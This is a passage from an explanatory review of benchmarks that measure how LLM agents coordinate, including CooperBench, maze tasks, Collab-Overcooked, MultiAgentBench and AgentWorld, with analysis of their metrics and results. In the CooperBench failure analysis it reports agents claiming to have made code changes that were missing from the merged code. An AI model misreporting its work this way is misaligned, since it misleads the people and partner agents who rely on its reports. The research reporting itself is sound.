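$$\binom{6}{2} = \frac{6 \times 5}{2} = 15$$

tasks for two copies of one model. Two different models would have 30, because either model can take either feature.

Pairing features within a pool produces many tasks from few features, but the tasks overlap a lot. The template library Jinja has three pools of ten features, which produce 135 of the 652 tasks, and each feature appears in nine of them. A model that can't build one feature will fail all nine, so the benchmark provides less evidence than 652 independent tasks would.

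One Jinja task concerns `groupby`, a filter that can sort a list of users into groups by city. The first agent has to add a `case_sensitive` option, which decides whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The second has to add a `reverse` option, which puts the groups in descending order. The options don't contradict each other, but both agents need to change the same line-up of parameters at the top of the function. A run goes like this:

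1. Each agent gets its own copy of the code in a separate container, with a description of its own feature only.
2. The agents work at the same time, taking up to 100 actions each. They can send each other messages, which appear in the recipient's next input, but neither can see the other's code.
3. When both have stopped, the grader merges their changes with git, the standard version-control program. If that fails, it tries keeping both sides' lines wherever they conflict. As a last resort, it uses a small model trained to fix trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation.
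4. The grader runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair passes only if both sets of tests pass.

The agents can divide the work differently, as long as the merged code has both features. Khatua and colleagues also wrote a joint solution for every pool and checked that it passes all the tests, so both features can always be built together. But when they merged the separate reference solutions, 77% of the pairs conflicted.

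### The solo baseline

To find out what working in a pair costs, Khatua and colleagues gave the same two features to one agent. This is the solo baseline. If $S_{\text{solo}}$ is its success rate and $S_{\text{pair}}$ the pair's, then

$$\text{coordination gap} = S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{pair}}, \qquad \text{share lost} = \frac{S_{\text{solo}} - S_{\text{pair}}}{S_{\text{solo}}}.$$

The second figure matters because a fall from 80% to 60% and a fall from 50% to 30% are both gaps of 20 points, but the first costs a quarter of the successes and the second costs 40%. These percentages come from the paper's counts of solved tasks:

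| Model | Solo | Pair of copies | Gap in points | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 28.1% | 20.2 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.1% | 25.8% | 21.3 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36.2% | 14.0% | 22.2 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 21.6% | 13.3% | 8.3 | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6.3% | 4.6% | 1.7 | 27% |

The two strongest models solved about a quarter of the tasks when working in pairs, roughly half as many as they solved alone. MiniMax-M2's score dropped the most, although it had solved far more tasks alone than the Qwen models. Qwen3-30B solved so few tasks alone that its score could hardly drop.

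The paper's abstract gives an average loss of 30% across models, but the five shares calculated from the counts average about 43%. Khatua and colleagues presented a version at a conference in October 2026 with a revised abstract that gives the loss as "at least 30%".

The gap between solo agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was narrower on hard tasks partly because Khatua and colleagues call a task hard if most models fail it alone, and a pair can't score far below a solo agent that nearly always fails.

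### What the messages achieved

The agents spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. To measure the effect of messaging, Khatua and colleagues ran the pairs again without the message channel. Most models produced fewer merge conflicts with messages, but none had a significantly higher success rate.

The grader's repairs affect this result. With git's standard merge alone, messages raised GPT-5's success rate from 13.9% to 20.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 12.3% to 16.7%. After the grader tried its other two ways of merging, GPT-5 scored 27.9% with or without messages. So messages helped these two models avoid conflicts, but mostly ones the grader could resolve anyway.

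Pairs in which an agent sent a plan in its first message had conflicts 29.4% of the time, compared with 51.5% for pairs without an opening plan. When tasks were sorted into eight groups by difficulty, the difference appeared in seven. Pairs that avoided conflicts mentioned line numbers 32.6 times per run, compared with 22.5 for pairs that had conflicts. They also sent about two planning messages for every question, compared with about 1.3.

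These are correlations. A run that opens with a clear plan may also be going better in other ways, and an agent may ask more questions because its run is already going badly.

### Where to edit and what to build

In the `groupby` task, the agents exchanged ten messages totaling more than 3,000 words. They agreed that they would both be working in lines 1161 to 1230 and discussed where each new parameter should go. The second agent decided to add both parameters to its own copy to avoid a conflict. It then reported that `case_sensitive` was on by default, but it should have been off to match Jinja's existing `sort` filter. Neither agent noticed the error, and the pair failed.

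Khatua and colleagues call agreement on where to edit "spatial" coordination and agreement on what to build "semantic" coordination. Their agents were much better at spatial coordination. This run would probably have succeeded if one agent had sent the other a single sentence giving the default value and asking it to use that value.

The prompt may explain some of the imbalance. It includes instructions to prevent merge conflicts, give exact file paths and line ranges, and share approaches early, but nothing about default values or the behaviour the two features should have in common. Agents that talked mainly about line numbers were following their instructions. Khatua and colleagues say that changing the prompt brought only marginal improvements, but the changes they describe were aimed at preventing conflicts, so those results don't show whether a prompt about behaviour would help.

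### Why the pairs failed

Khatua and colleagues read the records of 50 failed runs and assigned a main cause to each:

- **Expectation (42%):** one agent has explained what it is doing, but the other carries on as if that work didn't exist.
- **Commitment (32%):** an agent doesn't do what it promised, or says it has done something when the change is missing.
- **Communication (26%):** the agents don't exchange the information they need, for instance because one never answers the other's question.

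In one run, the agents had to add different text patterns to the same file. The first agent warned the second not to include its `guid` pattern, because that would cause a conflict. The second replied that it would add the complete section, including that pattern. The second agent's version lacked the curly braces the pattern needed, and the merge kept that version. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), an article about the study, uses the same exchange to show that fluent messages can hide a failure.

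In another run, an agent promised to add two parameters and later reported that it had added both, but only one was in the merged code. The other agent couldn't check the report because it couldn't open its partner's files.

The order of the three causes is uncertain. With 50 runs, 42% is 21 runs and 26% is 13, and another sample could easily reverse their order. The percentages also depend on how people interpreted the failures afterward, and they don't show how many of these runs would have succeeded if the agents had avoided the mistake.

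Khatua and colleagues suggest that training may contribute to the problem. Developers teach models to be wary of claims they can't verify, since users may try to mislead them, but an agent in a separate container has to rely on its partner's account of what is in the other copy. Nobody has tested this explanation. Successful pairs sometimes reduced the problem by making specific promises. They agreed on exact line ranges, or one agent offered two complete plans and the other picked one.

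### Three and four agents

In a small experiment with 46 tasks from three pools, Khatua and colleagues found that the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

Some of this drop would happen even if extra agents caused no extra trouble, because more features have to work. Suppose each agent brings one feature, every feature succeeds with the same probability $q$, and the features fail independently. Then two agents succeed with probability $q^2$, so

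$$q = \sqrt{0.686} \approx 0.828, \qquad q^3 \approx 0.57, \qquad q^4 \approx 0.47.$$

The observed rates are about 10 points below this forecast for three agents and 17 points below it for four. A larger drop than forecast is plausible because any two agents can interfere with each other, and the number of pairs grows from one with two agents to three with three agents and six with four.

The calculation assumes that each added agent was given its own feature. The paper says only that the cooperative setting stayed the same. CooperBench's published code defines that setting as any number of peers, "each assigned one feature", which makes the assumption likely but doesn't confirm it for this experiment. If the number of features had stayed at two, the forecast would be a constant 68.6% and the drop would be much more surprising.

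The evidence for an excess loss is also statistically weak. If each rate comes from 46 independent tasks, the 17-point difference has a standard error of about 12 points, because the forecast depends on a noisy two-agent score. None of the three percentages equals a whole number of tasks out of 46, so the counts are unclear. A better test would compare each team with a solo agent given the same three or four features. Without that baseline, the experiment can't separate the effect of adding agents from the effect of adding work.

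### Does the gap measure coordination?

The solo agent has a large advantage because it reads both feature descriptions, which CooperBench's documentation describes as having "perfect information about both features". Each member of a pair knows only half of the assignment and has to learn the rest through messages. The gap between solo and paired performance therefore reflects both the split information and any lack of skill at working together. Pairs also have an advantage, since the limit of 100 actions applies to each agent and a pair can do up to twice as much work as a solo agent, but they still do worse.

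In the first of two further tests described in the revised abstract, pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same constraints, while agents solved three out of ten. The tasks can therefore be solved despite the split information and separate copies. But experienced developers may also be better than these agents at implementing the features, so coordination may not explain the whole difference.

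In the second test, Khatua and colleagues address that objection by looking only at pairs of features where each agent could build its own feature alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks when working together. An agent that has built a feature once won't always build it again, but that can't explain a loss this large. If each agent repeated its success 85% of the time, independently of the other, both would succeed $0.85^2 \approx 72\%$ of the time. Much of the remaining loss must come from splitting the work.

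Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, told Stanford HAI that the result shows the key bottleneck is social intelligence, not coding skill. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the agents in the original experiments couldn't look at each other's code, which most programmers would find hard to work with. Human teams share their changes through a common repository so they don't have to rely on descriptions.

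### Sharing code as well as messages

CooperBench's researchers have since added a shared git repository, from which each agent can fetch the other's changes. They tested it with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness. The table combines results that CooperBench reports for a fixed set of 50 pairs with those from a run on the full benchmark in May 2026, described by CooperBench (2026):

| Setup | 50 pairs | Full benchmark |
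|---|---|---|
| Two peers, messages only | 26% | not given |
| One agent with both features | 48% | 56% |
| Two peers with shared git | 56% | 51% |
| Lead and member with a task list and shared files | 62% | 61% |

When the agents could only exchange messages, GPT-5.5 scored 22 points below its solo score, about the same gap as GPT-5 had. With shared git, it scored 8 points above its solo score on the 50 pairs and 5 points below it on the full benchmark. So using a newer model doesn't seem to have narrowed the gap by itself, but access to the other agent's code nearly closed it.

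The scores aren't strictly comparable with those from January because the later grader skips the repair that keeps both sides' lines and, after a conflict, tests only the first agent's code. These changes are harder on pairs of agents that can't see each other's work.

The 50-pair results are also noisy. In another run with the same model, harness and pairs, the solo agent passed 27 and the peers with git passed 25, which reverses the order in the table. In a simpler harness, mini-SWE-agent, the peers passed 42% and the solo agent 56%. CooperBench (2026) estimates the noise at about 7 points either way. The full run is better evidence, and in that run the peers with git still trailed the solo agent slightly.

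Most of the agents' remaining failures happened when their code was combined. In the full run, 56% of the pairs with shared git still had a merge conflict. In 72% of the failures, the final code was so broken that no tests ran. Another 32% of pairs submitted identical code, sometimes because both agents had copied one feature and lost the other.

The lead-and-member setup is closer to a designer-built team, because one agent has the job of combining the work. It scored higher but took longer. After the member finished, the lead typically took another two minutes to integrate the changes and rerun the tests, which was about as long as the member had taken to build its feature.

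Avoiding the merge also helps. In CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026), a second agent started from the first agent's finished code instead of working at the same time. On 14 pairs of closely connected features, this sequential design passed five, as many as a solo agent, while a parallel design passed two. The most common problem was that the second agent broke the first agent's feature. When each agent also had to leave a small test that later agents had to keep passing, the sequential design passed eight. This requirement didn't help on two other sets of pairs, and all of these samples are tiny.

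A larger search for losses of this kind checked 28 pairs for features that a solo agent had built successfully but a team had broken. It found none when the agents worked in sequence and seven when they worked in parallel. Working in sequence is slower, and the second agent no longer has to predict what its partner will do.

### Newer results

The highest reported CooperBench score for two peers is 79.1%, in *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). After something goes wrong, agents in this system can propose working rules, such as requiring a review before anyone changes a shared interface. Once the team adopts a rule, the software around the agents enforces it.

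That 79.1% excludes 183 pairs, or 28% of the benchmark, that Du and colleagues classified as broken. If no agent could have passed those pairs, the older scores were too low for both solo agents and teams. Without them, GPT-5's 315 solo successes would be 67% of the remaining 469 pairs, and its 183 team successes would be 39%. Teams would still have 42% fewer successes than solo agents, but the gap between their success rates would widen from 20 percentage points to 28.

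Du and colleagues also compared systems running the same model on 47 pairs. A solo agent passed 26 and two agents using *Relic* passed 28, while the benchmark's standard peer setup did worse than the solo agent. The difference of two is too small to show that a team is better, but the agents using *Relic* did at least as well as the solo agent.

Other tests suggest that newer agents can coordinate better than the standard setup indicates. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on tasks built from SWE-Bench Pro. When the agents' assignments complemented each other, their average pass rate was 76%, compared with 86% for a single agent, which the paper treats as the ceiling. When the assignments contradicted each other, the pass rate was 45%, compared with 62% for the single agent. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*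 (2026) found that recent coding agents work well with unfamiliar partners in the games Overcooked V2 and Yokai, though less reliably in the card game Hanabi.

### Half a maze each

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) uses a much simpler task to separate two difficulties that CooperBench combines. Two agents get copies of the same six-by-six maze, with different cells hidden in each copy, so that together the copies show the whole maze. The agents have to agree on every move, one at a time, but nobody tells them how to describe the maze or their position in it.

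The agents talk for up to 50 turns. GPT-4.1 then extracts the route they agreed on, and a program checks it against the real maze. If $a$ is the length of the shortest path from start to goal and $b$ is the distance still left from the last valid position, the score is

$$\frac{a - b}{a}.$$

A pair that stops two steps short of the goal on an eight-step path scores 0.75. A pair that finishes farther from the goal than it started gets a negative score.

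Davidson and colleagues tested 32 models in three conditions: one agent saw the whole maze, one agent saw two incomplete maps and had to combine them, or two copies of the same model each saw one incomplete map. Comparing the first two conditions shows how much performance drops when the information is split between maps, and comparing the last two shows how much it drops when an agent has to get the missing information from another agent. CooperBench has no equivalent of the second condition.

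About half the models solved the complete maze almost perfectly. Roughly a third did significantly worse with two incomplete maps, and nearly all did worse again when they had to work with a copy of themselves. The loss was especially large for small distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones. Good solo performance didn't guarantee good performance in a pair, even without code, merges or separate containers.

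Misunderstandings about notation caused some of the failures. In one run, an agent based on Grok-3 gave positions as row and column, while its partner read them as column and row. Neither agent noticed the mismatch at first because the start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order. The stronger model o3 usually avoided this problem by first fully describing its coordinate system, its starting position and the information it needed.

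### Mixed pairs

Khatua and colleagues reported results only for copies of the same model, but Davidson and colleagues also paired different ones. The order turned out to matter. When o3 spoke first to GPT-4.1-mini, the pair averaged 0.77, and when GPT-4.1-mini spoke first, it averaged 0.62. If $J(x, y)$ is the score when $x$ opens the conversation with $y$, then

$$J(\text{o3}, \text{mini}) - J(\text{mini}, \text{o3}) = 0.77 - 0.62 = 0.15.$$

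When the weaker model opened one conversation, o3 partly copied its style and planned one step at a time instead of establishing a full map.

A pair of different models rarely did better than two copies of the stronger model, and it could do worse than two copies of the weaker one. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1-mini each scored higher with a copy of itself than with the other. Their solo scores and their scores with copies were not enough to predict this. The odds of a disagreement were also about 40% lower for pairs of copies than for mixed pairs.

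To test the effect of the opening directly, Davidson and colleagues had o3 start a conversation with a weaker model, then replaced o3 with a copy of that model after the first exchange. That one message from o3 raised the score substantially, even though o3 had seen only its own half of the maze and couldn't have worked out the route. When two weak agents started the conversation and o3 later replaced one of them, o3 helped less the longer they had been talking.

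This is stronger evidence than CooperBench's figures on opening plans, because the researchers controlled who opened the conversation. It also suggests an easy way to improve weak pairs, at least in mazes, where both agents mainly need a common way of describing what they see. This may help less in coding, where agents that describe things the same way can still disagree about details such as a default value.

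## Scoring how agents cooperate: Collab-Overcooked and MultiAgentBench

A team can complete a task while cooperating badly. If two agents have to set a table for eight, one might do everything while the other stands idle, or both might lay out all eight places and then clear away the duplicates. A state-based check passes both runs because the table is set at the end, but it fails a pair that divided the work sensibly and ran out of time before placing the last fork. So some benchmarks also score the process, such as whether an agent asked for help when it needed it and whether its partner gave the right help.

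### A kitchen divided in two

*Collab-Overcooked* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a cooking game so that neither of its two agents, Alice and Bob, can make a dish alone. The ingredients, dishes, chopping board and blender are on Alice's side of the kitchen, and the pot, oven and delivery point are on Bob's. They pass items across a counter, the only thing both can reach. Both can see the whole kitchen, but only one knows the recipe, so they have to talk.

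Collab-Overcooked has 30 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The easiest take at least 7 actions, including 2 to help the partner, and the hardest take at least 34, including 19 to help the partner. The agents have 1.5 times the shortest possible completion time to finish each task.

Recipes have fixed steps, so Sun and colleagues could write down the sequences of actions that complete each task. Their process scores compare each agent's actions with these reference sequences.

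### Scoring a request and a response

Let $h$ be the actions an agent has taken and $n$ their number. Let $g$ be a reference sequence for that agent and $m$ its length. $D(h,g)$ is the number of reference steps, counting from the first, that the agent has done in the right order. The trajectory efficiency score is

$$\text{TES}(h) = \max_g \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,D(h,g)}{m + \beta^2 n}, \qquad \beta = 0.95.$$

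An agent that does exactly the reference steps scores 1. Both missing steps and extra steps lower the score.

The incremental score, ITES, is the change in TES when an agent adds some actions $a$ to its history:

$$\text{ITES}(a, h) = \text{TES}(h \text{ followed by } a) - \text{TES}(h).$$

To score a request, $a$ is what one agent asks its partner to do, and $h$ is the partner's history. To score a response, $a$ is what the partner then does. If a task requires $N$ collaborations, the scores for initiating and responding are

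$$\text{IC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\text{ITES}(a^{\text{request}}_i, h) > 0\right], \qquad \text{RC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\!\left[\text{ITES}(a^{\text{response}}_i, h) > 0\right],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. A last measure, progress completeness (PC), is the average of the agents' TES values when the run ends.

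Suppose Bob knows that the order is a baked potato on a plate. Alice's reference has four steps: pick up a potato, put it on the counter, pick up a plate, put it on the counter. The run goes like this:

1. Bob asks for a potato. The two requested steps would raise Alice's TES from 0 to 0.66, so the request counts as correct.
2. Alice puts a potato on the counter, which also counts as correct, and Bob bakes it.
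3. Bob asks for a plate. This would raise Alice's TES from 0.66 to 1, so the request is correct.
4. Alice puts an onion on the counter instead. Alice has now taken four actions, but only the first two match the reference, and TES falls to $1.9025 \times 2 / (4 + 0.9025 \times 4) = 0.50$. The response is wrong.

Both of Bob's requests were correct, so IC is 100%, but only one of Alice's two responses was, so RC is 50%. If time runs out at this point and Bob has done three of six steps with no wasted steps, Bob's TES is 0.66 and PC is 0.58. A success rate would show only that the task failed, not that Bob's requests were correct and one of Alice's responses was wrong.

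This formula counts an opening request as correct if it scores above zero, so a request for one useful step and three useless ones would pass. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list every good sequence in a more complex environment, so good sequences missing from the list would score poorly there.

### Results in the kitchen

Sun and colleagues tested 13 models in the version published in November 2025. The figures below come from an earlier version with 11 models, all from January 2025 or earlier. Both agents used the same model, and each level had 50 runs.

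| Model | Success, level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 6 | PC, level 4 | PC, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 98% | 82% | 30% | 82.8 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 68% | 34% | 4% | 44.4 | 22.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88% | 56% | 22% | 6% | 50.0 | 33.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 78% | 14% | 8% | 0% | 30.8 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70% | 22% | 6% | 0% | 45.0 | 17.7 |
| o1-mini | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 24.8 | 13.1 |
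| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.4 | 4.5 |

DeepSeek-R1 did best but used 18.6 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Ten people who had ten seconds per step to think and communicate did well at every level, so the hard tasks are feasible.

At level 4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B made almost the same average progress, but GPT-4o finished 34% of its runs and Llama only 6%. A reader who saw only the success rates might conclude that the Llama pairs barely cooperated, and one who saw only PC might think the two models were equally useful.

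Most models with at least 14 billion parameters were better at responding to a partner's request than at making one. Sun and colleagues attribute this to models' strength at following instructions. Making a request is also harder, because the agent has to work out what the dish needs next, while its partner is told. Models also did worse on the same collaborative step when it came later in a recipe.

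In failed requests, the models had put too much attention weight on the recipe and too little on the rules for collaborating. Sun and colleagues tested whether this caused the failures by adjusting the attention weights in two Qwen models to match successful cases. Performance on the previously failed cases improved by 35% to 64%, which is better evidence that the attention pattern caused the failures than the correlation alone.

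### Kitchens where help is optional

In the divided kitchen, an agent can only succeed by asking for help, so the test can't show whether it knows when help is worthwhile. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds kitchens in which either agent could finish alone. The only benefit of cooperating there is to save time, and sometimes an agent can fetch a plate faster than it can ask for one. Comparing results from the two kinds of kitchen separates an agent's ability to cooperate when it must from its ability to judge when it should.

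The success rate is a weaker measure of cooperation in the new kitchens because one agent can do all the work, so the study also looked at duplicated work, how promptly partners respond, whether messages are useful, and how much the results depend on the partner. It tested models from three families in different pairings of roles. High success rates often came with redundant actions, late or unanswered requests, and corrections from the program that checks whether actions are legal. Prompting agents to reason about their partner's beliefs improved some measures but didn't reliably fix these problems.

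Agents may also fail to help each other even when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models in this situation, with all agents instructed to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Across the eight models, general ability didn't predict how well a model cooperated.

### MultiAgentBench

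Reference sequences work for recipes but not for open-ended tasks such as writing a research proposal. *MultiAgentBench* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2025) relies on language models to judge the process instead. It has six scenarios:

- **Research:** agents with different expertise write a proposal together.
- **Minecraft:** agents build a structure in the game.
- **Database:** five agents each investigate a different possible cause of a fault.
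- **Coding:** agents develop software together.
- **Werewolf:** in a game of hidden roles, a group of werewolves tries to deceive the villagers.
- **Bargaining:** agents negotiate over shared resources, each for its own gain.

Each of the four cooperative scenarios has 100 test cases.

Designers or a language model divide each task into milestones. During the run, another model decides which milestones the team has reached and which agents contributed. If a team has $N$ agents and $M$ milestones, and agent $j$ contributed to $n_j$ of them, the milestone score is

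$$\text{KPI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{n_j}{M} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j.$$

This average can't show whether one agent did all the work. If a team of three reaches four milestones, the score is $4/12$, or 33%, whether one agent reaches all four alone or the agents reach two, one and one. Only the individual figures, $n_j/M$, distinguish the two cases. A team can score higher if several agents contribute to the same milestone, but the extra contributions could be joint work or duplicated work.

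The score also tends to fall as teams grow. If each milestone has exactly one contributor, a team that reaches them all scores $1/N$, which is 100% for one agent and 14% for seven. Zhu and colleagues found that the milestone score fell as they went from one agent to seven, which they attribute to the greater complexity of collaboration. The formula could produce such a fall even if larger teams worked just as well.

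A separate task score measures the final result. Fixed rules determine this score in the Minecraft, database, coding and Werewolf tasks, while a model grades the research and bargaining tasks using a scoring guide.

A model judge marks the agents out of five for communication and for planning, and the coordination score is the average of the two. The communication mark is based on the task, the agents' profiles and their messages. The planning mark covers how well the agents organise tasks, keep to their roles and adapt. Agents that send no messages get zero for communication, even if they coordinate perfectly.

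### Do good coordination marks go with good results?

Zhu and colleagues tested five models, two from OpenAI and three from Meta's Llama family. GPT-4o-mini had the highest task score in four of the six scenarios. The table shows the highest-scoring model on each measure. The last column is the rank correlation between the five models' task and coordination scores, calculated from the paper's results. It is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both scores and −1 if the orders are opposite.

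| Scenario | Highest task score | Highest coordination score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | GPT-4o-mini, 84.1 | Llama-3.3-70B, 72.0 | −0.6 |
| Minecraft | GPT-4o-mini, 33.6 | Llama-3.1-70B, 75.0 | −0.5 |
| Database | Llama-3.1-70B, 53.0 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 60.9 | −0.1 |
| Coding | GPT-4o-mini, 65.1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 76.2 | −1.0 |
| Bargaining | GPT-4o-mini, 74.5 | GPT-4o-mini, 74.2 | 0.3 |
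| Werewolf | Llama-3.3-70B, 36.3 | Llama-3.3-70B, 76.3 | 0.9 |

MultiAgentBench calls the coordination score a good indicator of the task score because one model leads on both in three scenarios, but its results show this in only two, bargaining and Werewolf. In all four scenarios where the agents share a goal, models with better coordination scores tended to have worse task scores. Five models are too few to show that good coordination predicts worse task scores, but these results don't support the paper's claim.

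The most extreme case is Llama-3.1-70B in Minecraft, which scored 75 out of 100 for coordination and 0.21 for the task. Zhu and colleagues conclude that coordination can't make up for a lack of skill at the task. That may be right, but the judge may also be giving high scores to plans that sound organised even when the agents can't carry them out.

Zhu and colleagues also compared their metrics with human ratings. Agreement would show that the judge's scores reflect what people consider good communication, but not that the communication helped, because people can also mistake a fluent exchange, like some of those in CooperBench, for a useful one.

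The benchmark also compares four communication layouts on the research tasks. The star is centralized and the graph is decentralized, like the teams that Kim and colleagues tested. The tree adds planners below the star's central planner, and in the chain, each agent passes its decision to the next. The graph performed best on the tasks and used tokens most efficiently, with the star close behind on task score. The tree performed worst and used a lot of tokens.

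The planning method also mattered. Zhu and colleagues report that milestone achievement rose by 3% when the planner recorded what it expected to happen and compared this with the actual result. Planning by group discussion did worst on every measure. All of these results come from one scenario, in which a model also judges the final proposal, so the rankings of layouts and planning methods are tentative.

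### Counting calls to other agents

A program can measure cooperation without a judge if agents engage each other through tool calls. *Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in three tasks for simulated robot arms, such as packing groceries into a bin. In its most autonomous setting, one randomly chosen agent starts active and can call a tool to activate or release others. Gaia2's main agent doesn't have that choice.

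The benchmark reports two ratios:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{\text{calls that activate or release agents}}{\text{all tool calls}}, \qquad \text{SO} = \frac{\text{calls that activate agents}}{\text{calls that activate or release agents}}.$$

The second denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. Overall, CT is 7.09% and SO is 96.42%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents rarely ask others for help and rarely release them afterwards.

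A low CT doesn't necessarily mean poor cooperation. A team of three needs only two calls to activate everyone, which is 20% of a run with 10 calls but 5% of a run with 40, even if the agents cooperate equally well in both. Individual CT scores also don't track success closely. When agents organised themselves, GPT-5 completed the packing task with a CT of 5.73% but failed the sorting task with 10.81%.

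A high SO is also hard to interpret, because some tasks need every robot. In the cabinet task, three robots have to work together to fetch a cup and a mug, and releasing one early could make the task impossible. To show that an agent should have released a helper, the grader would have to determine when the helper's work was finished.

### Fewer coordination errors, less done

*COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which process measures and results moved in opposite directions. Its agents collect resources and make tools in a survival game. To collect valuable resources, a team needs the right tools and several agents in the right place at the same time. For each attempt to collect something, the program records how far the team fell short of these requirements.

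Three GPT-5.4 agents working independently averaged 809.0 points. When one of them led the others, they averaged 266.8, although they made fewer errors of every kind. The average shortfall in tools and other prerequisites, for instance, fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Scores varied widely across the five runs in each setting, but the difference between the averages is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is probably not just luck.

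Talking took time, and thinking time counted against the limit, so the teams with a leader completed 68 steps instead of 100. That explains only part of the loss, because they also scored less than half as much per step. Another possible reason is that the error measure covers only what a team attempts, so a team that sticks to easy resources makes few errors. Yang and colleagues noticed this caution in teams that discussed their plans in turn, where later speakers tended to follow earlier ones and were less likely to move on to new resources. Six GPT-5.4 agents with this arrangement had no shortfall in prerequisites but averaged 34.6 points, compared with 691.4 for six agents working independently.

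### Tracing which actions helped

Shu, Zhang and colleagues' *AgentWorld* (2026) measures the share of all actions that contributed to a team's success. Teams of 3 to 20 agents with different skills work together in a role-playing game. After a success, a language model works backwards from the action that completed the task and identifies, round by round, which earlier actions made it possible. In one run, a lumberjack's logs let two other agents craft what they needed, and 12 of the 27 actions contributed, or 44%.

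Shu and colleagues argue that asking a judge yes-or-no questions about causes is more reliable than asking for a collaboration rating from 1 to 5. A human annotator agreed with the judge on 69 of 84 such questions, which is substantial agreement, but only one person did the checking.

| Model | Success | Messages per task | Contributing share, all tasks | Contributing share, successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
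| Gemini 3 Flash | 52% | 11.0 | 0.320 | 0.609 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45% | 26.6 | 0.294 | 0.653 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36% | 44.1 | 0.206 | 0.571 |
| DeepSeek R1-70B | 20% | 7.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 |

(The last figure for DeepSeek is calculated from its other scores.)

Failed tasks count as zero, so the overall score is the success rate multiplied by the average share of actions that helped on successful tasks. For Gemini 3 Flash, that is $0.52 \times 0.609 \approx 0.32$. Shu and colleagues take the 0.320 to mean that less than a third of actions contributed, even for the best model, but on the tasks the team completed, an average of about 61% of its actions helped.

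The models therefore rank in mostly the same order by overall score as by success rate. Three different judge models produced the same overall ranking, but that is weak evidence that the judges are reliable, because success doesn't depend on them. When only successful tasks are counted, the ranking changes and the gaps are small. Even that comparison isn't quite fair, since a weak model may succeed only on tasks where little can go wrong.

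### When a process score is worth having

The main objection to process scores is that they can reward talk that achieves nothing. Agents trained to raise a communication score could learn to write longer plans and more polite replies, which would use more time and tokens. MultiAgentBench's Minecraft result and the cautious teams in COOP² show that teams can get good process scores and still have very poor results.

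Defenders of process scores can answer that they should be read alongside the success rate, where they can help a developer decide what to fix. For example, a pair of agents that makes good requests but responds to them badly needs a different fix from a pair that never asks for help. This argument is strongest for measures tied to progress, such as IC and RC, which credit a message only if the requested action would advance the task.

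A process score should also predict a result that isn't part of the score. Using AgentWorld's overall score to predict success on the same runs would be circular, because the score already includes success. A fairer test would score the process on one set of tasks, then check whether adding that score to the models' solo scores improves predictions of the team's success on other tasks. If it doesn't, the process score adds little.

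Researchers can also change the process and check whether the results change. When Shu and colleagues stopped the Gemini 3 Flash agents in AgentWorld from sending messages, their success rate fell from 52.0% to 22.9%, so the messages helped. In CooperBench's original experiments, removing messages made no significant difference to success. A good measure of communication should therefore give the AgentWorld team a high score and most of the CooperBench pairs a low one, even if the pairs' messages sound sensible.

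## Agents with different interests: Concordia and CoopEval

Most of the teams described so far shared a goal, so a benchmark could give each team one score. Agents that work for different people may not share one. Researchers often study this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In this version, A's points come first:

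| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 points by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they would have gotten 2 each if both had cooperated. A social dilemma is a situation like this, where each player's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

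Success in the game can be measured by a player's individual return, which is its own points ($u_A$ or $u_B$), or by total welfare, which is the sum of both players' points, $W = u_A + u_B$. If both players are cooperating and A switches to defecting, A's return rises from 2 to 3 while total welfare falls from 4 to 3. Scoring by return would therefore favour A's switch, while scoring by welfare would favour an agent that keeps cooperating even when others exploit it.

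An agent's return also depends on its partners. If a share $q$ of them cooperate, the average returns are

$$\text{cooperator: } 2q, \qquad \text{defector: } 3q + (1-q) = 1 + 2q.$$

A defector always gets one point more than a cooperator would with the same partners. But an agent that always defects averages 3 points among cooperators and only 1 among other defectors.

### Unfamiliar partners

An agent may cooperate well only with the partners and in the situations that its developer had in mind. Melting Pot, a DeepMind benchmark for agents trained by trial and error, tests them with new partners and in new situations. It separates the rules of a situation from the other agents in it, so researchers can change either one.

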